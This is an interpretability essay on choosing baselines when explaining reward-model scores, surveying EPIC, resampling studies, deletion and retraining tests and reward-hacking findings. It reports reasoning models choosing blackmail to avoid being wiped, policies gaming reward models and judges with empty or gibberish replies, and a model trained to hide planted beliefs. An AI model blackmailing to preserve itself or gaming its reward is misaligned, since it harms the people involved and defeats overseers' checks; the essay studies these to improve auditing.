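Gleave and colleagues remove shaping with a formula instead of a search. They wanted to measure how far apart two rewards are, ignoring differences that cannot affect the best policy. Their distance, called EPIC, first converts each reward to a canonical form:

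$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

$S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. The first average is the reward for a random transition from $s'$, the state the agent has reached, and the second is the reward for a random transition from $s$, the state it left. If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, the step's reward goes up and the first average goes down by the same amount. The second average cancels the potential of $s$ in the same way, and the third removes any constant. EPIC then measures the correlation between the two canonical forms.

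In the two-step example, suppose each random state is equally likely to be the start, middle or end, and every jump earns 0 except the one from middle to end, which earns 1. The canonical rewards of the two steps are then 0.22 and 0.56, whether the original rewards are 0 and 1 or 5 and −4. These values depend on the distribution of random states. If each random state is instead the end 80% of the time and the start or middle 10% of the time each, the canonical rewards are 0.72 and 0.12, so the first step gets most of the credit. The formula removes the arbitrary potential by comparing each step with random jumps, so a user who chooses the distribution of those jumps is again choosing a baseline.

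Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards with the true reward in a maze, using moves sampled from random play, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. All three ways of sampling ranked the learned rewards in the same order, but the choice mattered a great deal for a fifth reward, Mirage, which they had designed to be higher near a distant false goal than at the real one. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 with moves from random play, 0.00005 with the expert's and 0.397 with the mixture. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly, and only the mixture produced a distance large enough to predict this. Random play rarely reached the false goal, and the expert had even less reason to go there.

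Changes other than shaping can also be harmless. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. The canonical form doesn't remove this difference. *STARC* (2023) accounts for such changes in proving that no distance of EPIC's kind is sound.

### The level as a fact about the network

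All these arguments are about what the data determine. But a trained network outputs a particular number for each input, and an attribution against a fixed baseline can describe those numbers correctly. That another network would have fitted the data equally well matters less to someone who is about to use this one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide the best evidence that the level can be useful. They pooled replies to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when selecting training data. People had rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The average rating was 2.83 for the whole pool and between 3.20 and 3.33 for the kept replies, depending on which of six reward models scored them.

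They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other replies to the same prompt. An attribution divides up this same difference when its baseline is a sample of replies to the same prompt. The subtraction cannot change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the selected replies' ratings for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were in models trained only on preferences, whose training loss does not determine the overall level of scores for a prompt. That level was still informative, presumably because the network had learned features of good replies that carry over from one prompt to another.

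Training on human ratings can improve the level of a reward model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of the selected replies by 0.118 points, even though the model without it was slightly better at ranking replies to the same prompt.

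None of this makes a particular score a reliable standard. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of replies in one half of the data kept 26 to 35% in the other half, but 46 to 60% in a related dataset. In that dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in the human ratings. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, the description published with a reward model trained on both preferences and ratings, warns users not to compare its scores across prompts. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between language models trained on data selected with the subtraction and those trained on data selected without it.

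### Which uses depend on the level

A developer can test whether the level of the reward matters in a given use by changing the reward in a way the training data could not have ruled out, then rerunning the rest of the process. For some uses, the answer follows from the mathematics.

| Use of the reward | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several replies to one prompt | Any constant for each prompt |
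| Finding the best policy for a chatbot, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy | Any constant for each prompt |
| Finding the best policy for an agent rewarded at each step | Potential shaping |
| Keeping the top 30% of replies across prompts | The same constant for all prompts |
| Accepting every reply above a fixed score | None |

An explanation for the first two uses should keep the prompt fixed, or compare replies within each prompt before comparing prompts. For an agent, it is safer to explain advantages or differences in return than the rewards of single steps. However, if a program discards any partial solution whose latest step has a negative score, the raw step scores determine which solutions it keeps. Shaping would make it discard the successful two-step path, so an auditor of that program should explain the raw scores.

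When the reward level affects the outcome, we should next check whether it corresponds to anything outside the network. Comparing it with human ratings of replies to many different prompts would show this, as long as the prompts resemble those the system will receive. Without such evidence, an attribution against a fixed baseline can explain why a filter kept a reply, but it can't explain what made the reply good enough to keep.

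Retraining the reward model with a different random seed would show how much of an attribution comes from the data. Reward differences between replies to the same prompt should be more stable than the reward level, but they also vary. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained with the same settings, the resulting models disagreed about which reply was better in 15 to 19% of same-prompt pairs.

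## Whether the baseline must be something that could occur

A reward model returns a score for any input, including inputs no policy would ever produce. Researchers disagree about whether those scores belong in an explanation. Some argue that a model's response to an impossible input reveals little about its response to real ones. They make this objection to marginal sampling, which splices examples together, and it applies equally to null tokens in the middle of a reply. Others argue that a policy in training searches for whatever scores highly, so an auditor should try strange inputs before the policy does. Michaud and colleagues, for example, exposed a fault in a reward model with an image that showed neither a goal nor an agent standing on one, which their gridworld could never produce.

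### Inserted sentences and resampled sentences

The main evidence for plausible inputs comes from reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four of them a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes decides to blackmail him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each model that led to blackmail. They then had the model continue 100 times from each sentence to see how that sentence changed the final decision.

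They also tried to steer the reasoning away from blackmail by adding a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or otherwise prompted the model to reconsider. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. They got the rest by having the model write many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and keeping those with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences are on-policy, because the model could plausibly have produced them there.

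Sentences from the first three sources had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and when Macar and colleagues chose the positions at random.

They also compared the text just before and just after each added sentence. The table gives the results for blackmail.

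| Source of the sentence | No local effect (%) | Acknowledged, same plan (%) | Plan changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |

Inserted sentences had no local effect more than twice as often as resampled ones. But the two kinds changed the plan at nearly the same rate, so most of the gap comes from resampled sentences that the model acknowledged without changing its plan. The change in the final decision is much stronger evidence than this gap.

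A language model's next words depend only on the text so far, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference between handwritten and resampled sentences must therefore come from what they say and how well they fit. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go almost anywhere, while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", casts doubt on the specific idea just before it. Some of the resampled sentences' advantage may come from being more specific rather than more likely. Macar and colleagues found that using the model's own word probabilities to help choose insertions did not close the gap, which supports this explanation.

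Text from another context can also have a large effect if it fits. In a separate experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Macar and colleagues moved the opening of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer.

On mathematics problems, the local results were reversed. Handwritten sentences had no effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences, although the average local effect of resampled sentences was still slightly higher on a 0-to-5 scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. An auditor therefore can't assume in advance whether inserted text will affect a model's output.

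### From decisions to rewards

Macar and colleagues measured a decision, so applying their result to rewards requires repeating the comparison with a reward model's score as the outcome. There are two ways to do this.

In one version, the policy continues after the added sentence and the reward model scores the finished text. If the policy carries on as though the sentence weren't there, the ending will be much the same and the sentence will probably get little credit. This is close to the original experiment.

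In the other version, someone swaps one sentence in a finished text and the reward model scores the edited text directly. The policy isn't involved, so its tendency to ignore foreign sentences is irrelevant. The score depends on how the reward model responds to a sentence that doesn't fit, and *Thought Branches* didn't test any reward models. A reward model might ignore the sentence, or it might penalise the whole text for being incoherent.

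### Content that returns after removal

Removing a sentence causes a different problem, because the model often makes the same point again later. Macar and colleagues measure how persistent a sentence is by counting how many resamplings its removal takes:

1. Return to the sentence and have the model continue from there.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
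3. If it is close enough, return to that sentence, resample from there and add one to the count.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is close enough, or at a fixed limit.

They call the count the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds.

Macar and colleagues then compared two measures of importance. Let $A$ be the model's final response with sentence $S_i$ in place, $A'$ its response after resampling, and $T_j$ the new sentence at position $j$. The symbol $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from", and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, with 0 for identical ones. The two measures are

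$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\big].$$

One measure of a sentence's importance requires only that its replacement be different, while a second requires that its content never return. By the first measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. By the second, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, while those about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues think the statements about survival mostly justify a decision the model would have reached anyway, though they don't consider this definitive.

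The result for plans follows partly from how it is measured. Reasoning that ends in blackmail usually contains a plan for blackmail, so selecting runs without the plan mostly selects runs without the blackmail.

An invented example shows how the ranking can change. Suppose a reply containing a plan and a caveat has an expected reward of 0.8. The expected reward would be 0.2 without the plan and 0.7 without the caveat. After one resampling, the plan returns 90% of the time and the caveat 10%.

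| Sentence | Average reward after one resampling | Credit after one resampling | Credit if the content stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Caveat | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The caveat gets more credit than the plan after one resampling, but the plan gets six times as much as the caveat when the content stays out. Both columns are correct. The plan gets only 0.06 after one resampling because this policy would nearly always have made the plan anyway. The 0.6 measures the effect of having a plan at all, much as deleting a message measures the effect of its presence.

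Keeping content out also makes the baseline less plausible, especially when the content is persistent. The model might have written each new sentence, but if the plan has a 90% chance of returning at each of five points, it stays out of only one run in 100,000.

### Sentences that come back nearly the same

Resampling a sentence sometimes produces one with nearly the same meaning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, again with 100 continuations from each sentence. Calculations and restatements of the problem kept nearly the same meaning most often, and plans and expressions of doubt least often. Comparing a sentence with a replacement that means the same thing can't show whether the original mattered, so Bogdan and colleagues counted only replacements whose similarity to the original was below a threshold.

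They warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements pass this filter. With ten runs and a 50% success rate, the standard error is already 0.16.

Even so, resampling found influential sentences that an older, less natural test missed. The older test interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. Calculations seem most important under that test, while resampling gives more importance to plans and doubts. In one problem, the model was heading for a wrong answer of 20 until its thirteenth sentence began a different calculation, which led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forcing an immediate answer did not, because the model still had to do the calculation.

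If a policy always writes the same sentence, its outputs contain no alternative to score, just as the chatbot's outputs contained no false refund message. For example, if the policy always writes that 7 × 8 = 56, an auditor who wants to know how a process reward model scores "7 × 8 = 54" has to write the error themselves.

### The argument from optimisation

The case for strange inputs is that the reward model may have to score them after the audit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from one distribution of replies, and that using that model to train a policy produces another. The new policy may favour replies that were rare or absent in the preference data, so accuracy on that data doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

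One way to look beyond the data is to try every possible single-token reply. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten public reward models, using each to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The prompt never changes, so its arbitrary constant can't affect the ranking.

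The reward models' rankings differed greatly. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, and the other ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked words were mostly slurs and words for violence in one model and mostly code fragments in the other. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, in which such words often appear in rejected replies.

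Many of the models also overvalued common words. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more frequent words, even after controlling for how positive or negative the words were. A few answers, such as "depends", scored well as both the best thing and the worst.

This probe doesn't require choosing a baseline or a property to test in advance. But its results don't all matter equally. Training wouldn't push a policy towards code fragments that score badly, but it might teach the policy to avoid a minority group's name, which is an ordinary word. Trying every reply is also practical only for very short ones, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has over 16 billion pairs. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues had to search for high and low scores.

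### What policies have found

Policies sometimes produce inputs that a reward model's developers would not have thought to check. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training with one process reward model led a policy to write empty or nonsensical responses, which the reward model scored highly. With another, the policy wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found policies that earned nearly perfect process rewards but whose accuracy had stopped improving, and attributed 43% of the gain in reward to style.

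*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse in a policy trained against a language model that judged whether answers were correct. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens with no real content, and the judge kept accepting them. Some judges often accepted even a blank reply. When a judge does this, a blank reply is a useless baseline, because it gets the same score as a correct answer and leaves no difference to explain.

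Trying a few odd inputs may not be enough to find these faults. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading reward model gave average scores of −3.42 to random strings, 17.48 to good answers, and 43.78 to meaningless strings found by optimisation. An auditor who tried only the random strings would have concluded that the model handled gibberish well.

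Strange inputs are also useful for repairing reward models. Zhao and colleagues cut off 20,000 answers after the first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The judge then accepted almost none of the empty replies in their tests. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find unusual replies that one reward model scores highly and another disagrees about. These replies can then be used as training examples.

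However, some exploited inputs are ordinary. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's chatbots began to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI found it by comparing replies that the policy had written to the same task during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward favoured the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison used only the policy's own output, but OpenAI made it after users had noticed the habit, which had by then spread to replies without the Nerdy personality.

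### How rare an input training can reach

A policy's behaviour before training can reveal some faults in the reward. Luo and colleagues, who studied robots that open the wrong drawer, propose a check that needs only the untrained policy. They score a few hundred of its attempts and flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The check agreed with the results of training in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions beforehand. In a stacking task, it flagged one of three block arrangements. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

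The check can only assess failures that appear in the sample, and Luo and colleagues note that training also creates new behaviour. How much this matters depends on how rare the behaviour is at first. Suppose a certain kind of reply starts with probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more than every other reply. Since the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ weights replies by $e^{R/\beta}$, the share of this kind becomes

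$$\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, this share reaches one half when $\Delta$ is about $13.8\beta$. A sample of 512 replies has a 0.05% chance of containing such a reply, so an audit of the policy's usual behaviour would almost certainly miss something that the best policy does half the time.

But training can reinforce the reply only after the policy samples it. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs uses 5,040 attempts, which would have about a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-a-million reply if the policy didn't change. A run with ten million attempts would almost certainly include it. Training can also reach the reply gradually if each small change towards it raises the reward. Whether an input "could occur" therefore depends on the starting policy, how long training lasts and how strongly it favours high scores. An input with zero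 probability stays at zero in the formula, but a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost every string some tiny probability.

Plausible baselines are better for explaining why a particular reply earned its reward, or what the next round of training will reinforce. Strange inputs are better for finding out what a long or aggressive training run might exploit. A high score for a strange input is a warning that calls for checking whether training can reach that input, but it doesn't explain the scores that ordinary replies receive.

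### One experiment for both claims

A single experiment could test both claims on the same reward model. It would need both mathematics problems and open-ended tasks, since inserting sentences had different effects in the two settings.

1. Choose about fifty properties, such as expressing doubt or stopping after one step. Estimate each one's effect on the reward twice, once with alternatives that the starting policy wrote and once with inserted text, from handwritten sentences to blank replies and fragments. Score every text as it stands and again after the policy has continued it.
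2. Use each set of estimates to predict which properties training will make more common, and record the predictions.
3. Train several copies of the policy on the reward model, some with a strong penalty for leaving the starting policy and some with a weak one. Train other copies on a trusted measure of success, to separate the reward model's influence from the effects of training in general.
4. Count how often each property appears as training proceeds, and compare the counts with the predictions.

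If responses to impossible inputs reveal little about responses to real ones, estimates from inserted text should be less accurate than estimates from the policy's own text throughout training. If training pushes the policy toward strange inputs, estimates from its own text should become less accurate later in training, especially when the penalty is weak, and estimates from inserted text should have identified the properties they missed. Both could be true at different stages, with estimates from the policy's own text predicting the early changes and estimates from inserted text predicting the later ones.

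Two recent studies suggest controls. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) has another model paraphrase part of the reasoning. Scoring such paraphrases would show how much another model's wording affects the reward when the meaning stays the same. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserts text into a model's response and later asks the model about tampering. Asking the policy the same question would show whether the insertions it ignores are the ones it can recognise as text it didn't write.

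## Whether any test can choose the baseline

An experiment that could score any explanation fairly would settle the choice of baseline, but Sarpong and Commey doubt that any experiment can. They argue that when two methods explain the same output differently, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. On this view, an analyst picks a baseline to fit a question and reports the choice. Other researchers have tried to rank baselines by experiment, most often by removing parts of the input.

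### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the part with the most credit, then the part with the next most, and records the output after each step. If the explanation is right, the output should fall quickly. For an input with $d$ parts and an order of removal $u$, the score is

$$\text{Deletion}(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} R\big(x \text{ with the first } i \text{ parts of } u \text{ replaced}\big),$$

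and lower is better. An insertion test starts with every part replaced and restores the parts in order of credit, so a higher total is better.

Both tests require a replacement for the removed part, and the choice of replacement is what is in dispute. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points per citation and 1 point per hundred words. A reply with one citation and 500 words then scores 8. A typical reply has no citations and 400 words.

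| Replacement for a removed part | Scores if length goes first | Scores if the citation goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3, then 0 (total 3) | 5, then 0 (total 5) |
| Value in a typical reply | 7, then 4 (total 11) | 5, then 4 (total 9) |

Length gets 5 points of credit against a baseline of zero and 1 against a typical reply, while the citation gets 3 against either. Each explanation does better than the other on the deletion test that uses its own baseline.

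Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that linear models in general have this problem. If removal sets a feature to zero, the output falls by the feature's weight times its value, so the best removal order runs from the largest product to the smallest. Integrated gradients and ablation both give that order with a zero baseline. If removal instead adds random noise to the feature, the average change in output depends on the feature's weight but not its value, so the best order depends only on the weights.

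They also tested 14,000 explanations of an image classifier's predictions, using 11 ways to fill in removed pixels, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and filters that keep only some of the image's frequencies. Changing the fill so altered how the attribution methods ranked by deletion score that a researcher could choose a fill to make a favoured method look good. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't stabilise the ranking.

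The insertion ranking was much more stable on this classifier, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill, and on average 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. So an attribution method can score well just by making the image look normal again in a few steps. Deletion's score came mostly from more ordinary images.

Picard and colleagues propose judging the fills directly by two criteria. A good fill should erase the information the model uses, which they measure by the fall in its outputs. It should also keep the image close to the training data, which they measure by comparing the network's internal activations with those for the nearest training image. None of the existing fills met both criteria, because those that erased more information also produced stranger images.

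They add that the fill should not depend on the image. An inpainting model, for example, will replace the snow behind a husky with more snow, even if the classifier recognises the husky by that snow. For their own fill, they optimise an image separately for each network so that the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero. This fill balanced the two criteria better than the existing fills did, and it looked very different from one network to the next.

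The criteria suit a test of what a classifier can still recognise, but they suit reward models less well. A typical reward model with zero activations outputs only the constant in its last layer, which is part of the reward's arbitrary level. Requiring a fill that ignores the input would also rule out targeted rewrites and alternatives from the policy, which are useful because they are tailored to the reply or conversation.

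### Contests between baselines

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared six baselines on five tabular datasets, including ones on card fraud and spam, using four attribution methods. They masked the features that received the most credit and measured how much the classifier's performance fell. No baseline was best in every case. Constants, blurring, the average of sampled training data and random noise centred on the input all did well. Uniform random values and the most distant data point often did little better than a random baseline. Uniform noise had, however, done well in an earlier test on photographs.

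Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data. But they masked features with random noise, and a different mask might have changed how the baselines ranked. Their comparison gives some reason to avoid the two weakest baselines on tabular data, but it can't show which of the others is best.

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) start from what a reader wants the sign of an attribution to mean. For example, a doctor studying Alzheimer's disease would want the sign to show whether a larger hippocampus makes the classifier more or less likely to predict that a patient is healthy. They recommend a baseline that leaves the classifier undecided between two classes, lies within the data, and is as close to the input as possible. The path from a more distant baseline may cross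 the boundary between the classes several times, so the attribution would mix slopes from different parts of the boundary.

However, this baseline tends to make every attribution positive. The shortest route away from the boundary follows the gradient, so a feature with a slope of −2 has a lower value at the input than at the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies the negative slope by a negative distance, so the feature gets positive credit even though raising its value would lower the output. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend examining the slope and the distance separately.

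The paper presents its positive attributions as a sign that the baseline is good, but they follow largely from how the baseline was chosen. Its experiments also cover only integrated gradients and synthetic data. A reward model has no boundary between classes, but a comparison of two replies has one where their rewards are equal. The guideline would then favour a baseline made by changing the preferred reply as little as plausibly possible until it ties with the other.

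### Retraining after removal

A fall in output during a deletion test may mean that the removed parts mattered, or only that the model was never trained on inputs damaged in this way. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these two effects by training new networks on the damaged images. They took the pixels that an attribution method ranked most important, between 10% and 90% of each training and test image, and replaced them with the average colour. They then measured the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on these images. The better the method is at finding informative pixels, the less accurate the new network should be.

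Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information. After retraining, integrated gradients with a black baseline did worse than a random ranking of pixels.

This test requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. The test also evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions. Suppose a reward model scores only length, and long replies in the data always have citations. If an experimenter hides the length of every reply and retrains, the new reward model can learn to score citations instead. Its accuracy won't fall, so length will appear unimportant.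 Hooker and colleagues recognise that features can be redundant and test several levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once every copy of the information is gone. A sharp fall would show that length and citations carry the same information, but not which of them the original model used.

A good score doesn't even prove that the attributions contain information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the same test. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because the test then removes solid blocks of the image, which lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% with a random rectangle of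 the same area removed.

### The impossibility theorem

Reading an attribution correctly can be as hard as testing it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses a feature's attribution to guess how the model responds to changes in that feature, such as whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the output. They prove that this guess cannot be reliably better than a coin flip under three conditions:

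- The attribution method is complete, and it is also linear. Linear means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value with marginal sampling have both properties.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
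- The model could be any function in a rich class, which includes functions that behave in a given way near the input and bend further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Suppose two reward models score only length, and both give 0 to an empty reply and 2 to a reply of 500 words. The first model's score rises steadily, even past 500 words. The second model's score peaks at 3 at 400 words and is falling at 500. With an empty reply as the baseline, completeness gives length a credit of 2 in both models. But from 500 words, a policy could raise its reward by writing more under the first model and less under the second. The proof generalises this example by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

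Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising one behaviour, such as a falling score, and specificity the chance of recognising the other, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem is then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip recognises each behaviour half the time and so reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight standard datasets (five of tables and three of images). For nearly all of them, integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but both baselines were often near chance.

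The attributions are still correct as divisions of $R(x) - R(x')$. The credit of 2 for length correctly explains why the reply outscored an empty one. But the theorem shows that this credit is not reliable evidence about nearby replies unless we know more about the model. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and a plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change.

The theorem also does not apply to direct queries, which measure the effect of a change by making it and scoring the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

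A baseline far from the input won't reliably show how small changes affect the reward, however well it performs in a deletion test. If the baseline is the same reply with exactly the change in question, the difference in reward measures the effect of that change directly. This is a good argument for matching the baseline to the question, as targeted rewrites are meant to do.

### Three tests for explanations of rewards

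A reward model allows some tests that a photograph classifier doesn't. The simplest is to write a reward function by hand and see whether an explanation recovers it. This can show that a method finds the features that really affect the reward and assigns no effect to irrelevant ones, as when Reber and colleagues checked that starting a review with a vowel had no effect.

But knowing the reward function doesn't settle how to divide the credit. In the example of the correct, flattering reply, the formula was known, but the credit given to flattery still depended on the comparison. Anyone who treats one of those credits as the true answer has already chosen the baseline. The test can also fail if a network is trained to learn the reward, because it may learn something else. Michaud and colleagues' gridworld model, for example, learned to penalise visible goals. Scoring explanations against the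 true reward would then favour the wrong explanation.

A second test uses explanations to predict the rewards of new trajectories or replies, as Wehner and colleagues did with a small network. Success shows that the explanations contain information that carries over to new cases, but a feature can predict the reward without causing it. He and colleagues used explanations to guess which of two replies the reward model FsfairX preferred. The guesses were right about 74.5% of the time, whether the explanations were based on Jiang and colleagues' list of properties or written by GPT-4o. Prediction alone could not distinguish the two sets, although GPT-4o's explanations had passed both editing tests far more often.

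Conditional sampling would have an unfair advantage in this test because it credits features that tend to occur with the real cause. Testing on data where those features and the cause no longer occur together would help. For example, if length drives the reward and long replies usually contain citations, the test should include long replies without citations.

A third test is to train a policy on the attributions. If the policy improves, the attributions are useful for training, which is the goal of SPRM, P2T and C3. The test can also rank baselines, as it did with P2T's null tokens, but it can't establish that the division of credit is correct. Li and colleagues prove that their way of redistributing rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and potential shaping also leaves it unchanged. Very different divisions of credit can therefore lead to the same policy and differ only in how quickly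 training finds it.

A wrong explanation could even train a better policy. Suppose a reward model overvalues flattery, and an explanation mistakenly gives flattery no credit. A policy trained on those credits would flatter less than one trained on accurate credits, so human judges might prefer it. The policy would improve because the explanation left out the fault that an auditor needs to find.

### An experiment with planted preferences

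A more decisive experiment would plant several preferences in one reward model and explain it with all five kinds of baseline. The experimenters would write a reward function, use it to label pairs of replies, and train the reward model on those labels. Each planted preference should cause trouble for some kind of explanation:

| Planted preference | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Correctness earns 2 points, flattery 1, and the two together 1 more | Counting shared credit twice |
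| The score rises up to 400 words and falls after that | Reading a distant comparison as advice about small changes |
| Citations have no effect but usually occur in long replies | Crediting a feature that the reward ignores |
| A false claim about a refund earns 10 points but is extremely rare | Missing faults outside the policy's usual behaviour |

The training data would need enough examples of the false refund claim for the reward model to learn its value, and the policy would have to make the claim very rarely. Before explaining anything, the experimenters should query the reward model directly to check that it learned all the preferences, and correct the answer key where it didn't. Every baseline should get the same number of reward-model runs and use the same method of dividing credit. The experimenters should also include random credits as a control, since Hooker and colleagues found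 that real methods can do worse than random.

The first score would be the number of planted preferences an analyst recovers from the explanations without knowing the list, minus a penalty for false alarms such as citations. Whether the model rewards flattery doesn't depend on a comparison, so one kind of baseline could score best on this test. Data samples and blank replies might well score higher than the policy's own alternatives, which would miss the refund claim and any flattery that the policy always includes.

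The second score would measure errors in credit. The corrected answer key gives exact credits for each stated comparison, such as with a blank reply or with the policy's usual reply, and every baseline would be tested on every comparison. If one baseline came closest on all of them, experiments could rank baselines outright. Each baseline would probably do best on the comparison it uses, partly because the answer key uses the same one. Exceptions would be the most informative results. For example, a network may score blank replies so erratically that a blank baseline gives inaccurate credits even for the comparison with a blank reply.

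In work on credit assignment, Li and colleagues come closest to this design. They check credits against known causes of reward and allow three baseline policies: random actions, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own policy. In one test, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where chance does. Both their method and the ordinary advantage correctly give the last action no credit in the chance branch. Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit when it leads to success through skill. The advantage doesn't give it more, because a random policy succeeds half the time in either branch. So even when the causes are known, the two methods assign different credit because they define credit differently.

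Other studies have tested whether auditors can recover hidden preferences or shortcuts, though not in reward models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses integrated gradients and other attribution methods to detect words that text classifiers use as shortcuts. *Diff Mining* (2026) studies a language model that was given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. Giving the model Spanish or multilingual text brought out words for colours, which pointed to a planted belief that Spanish replies score higher if they mention a colour. An auditor who used only English text might have missed it.

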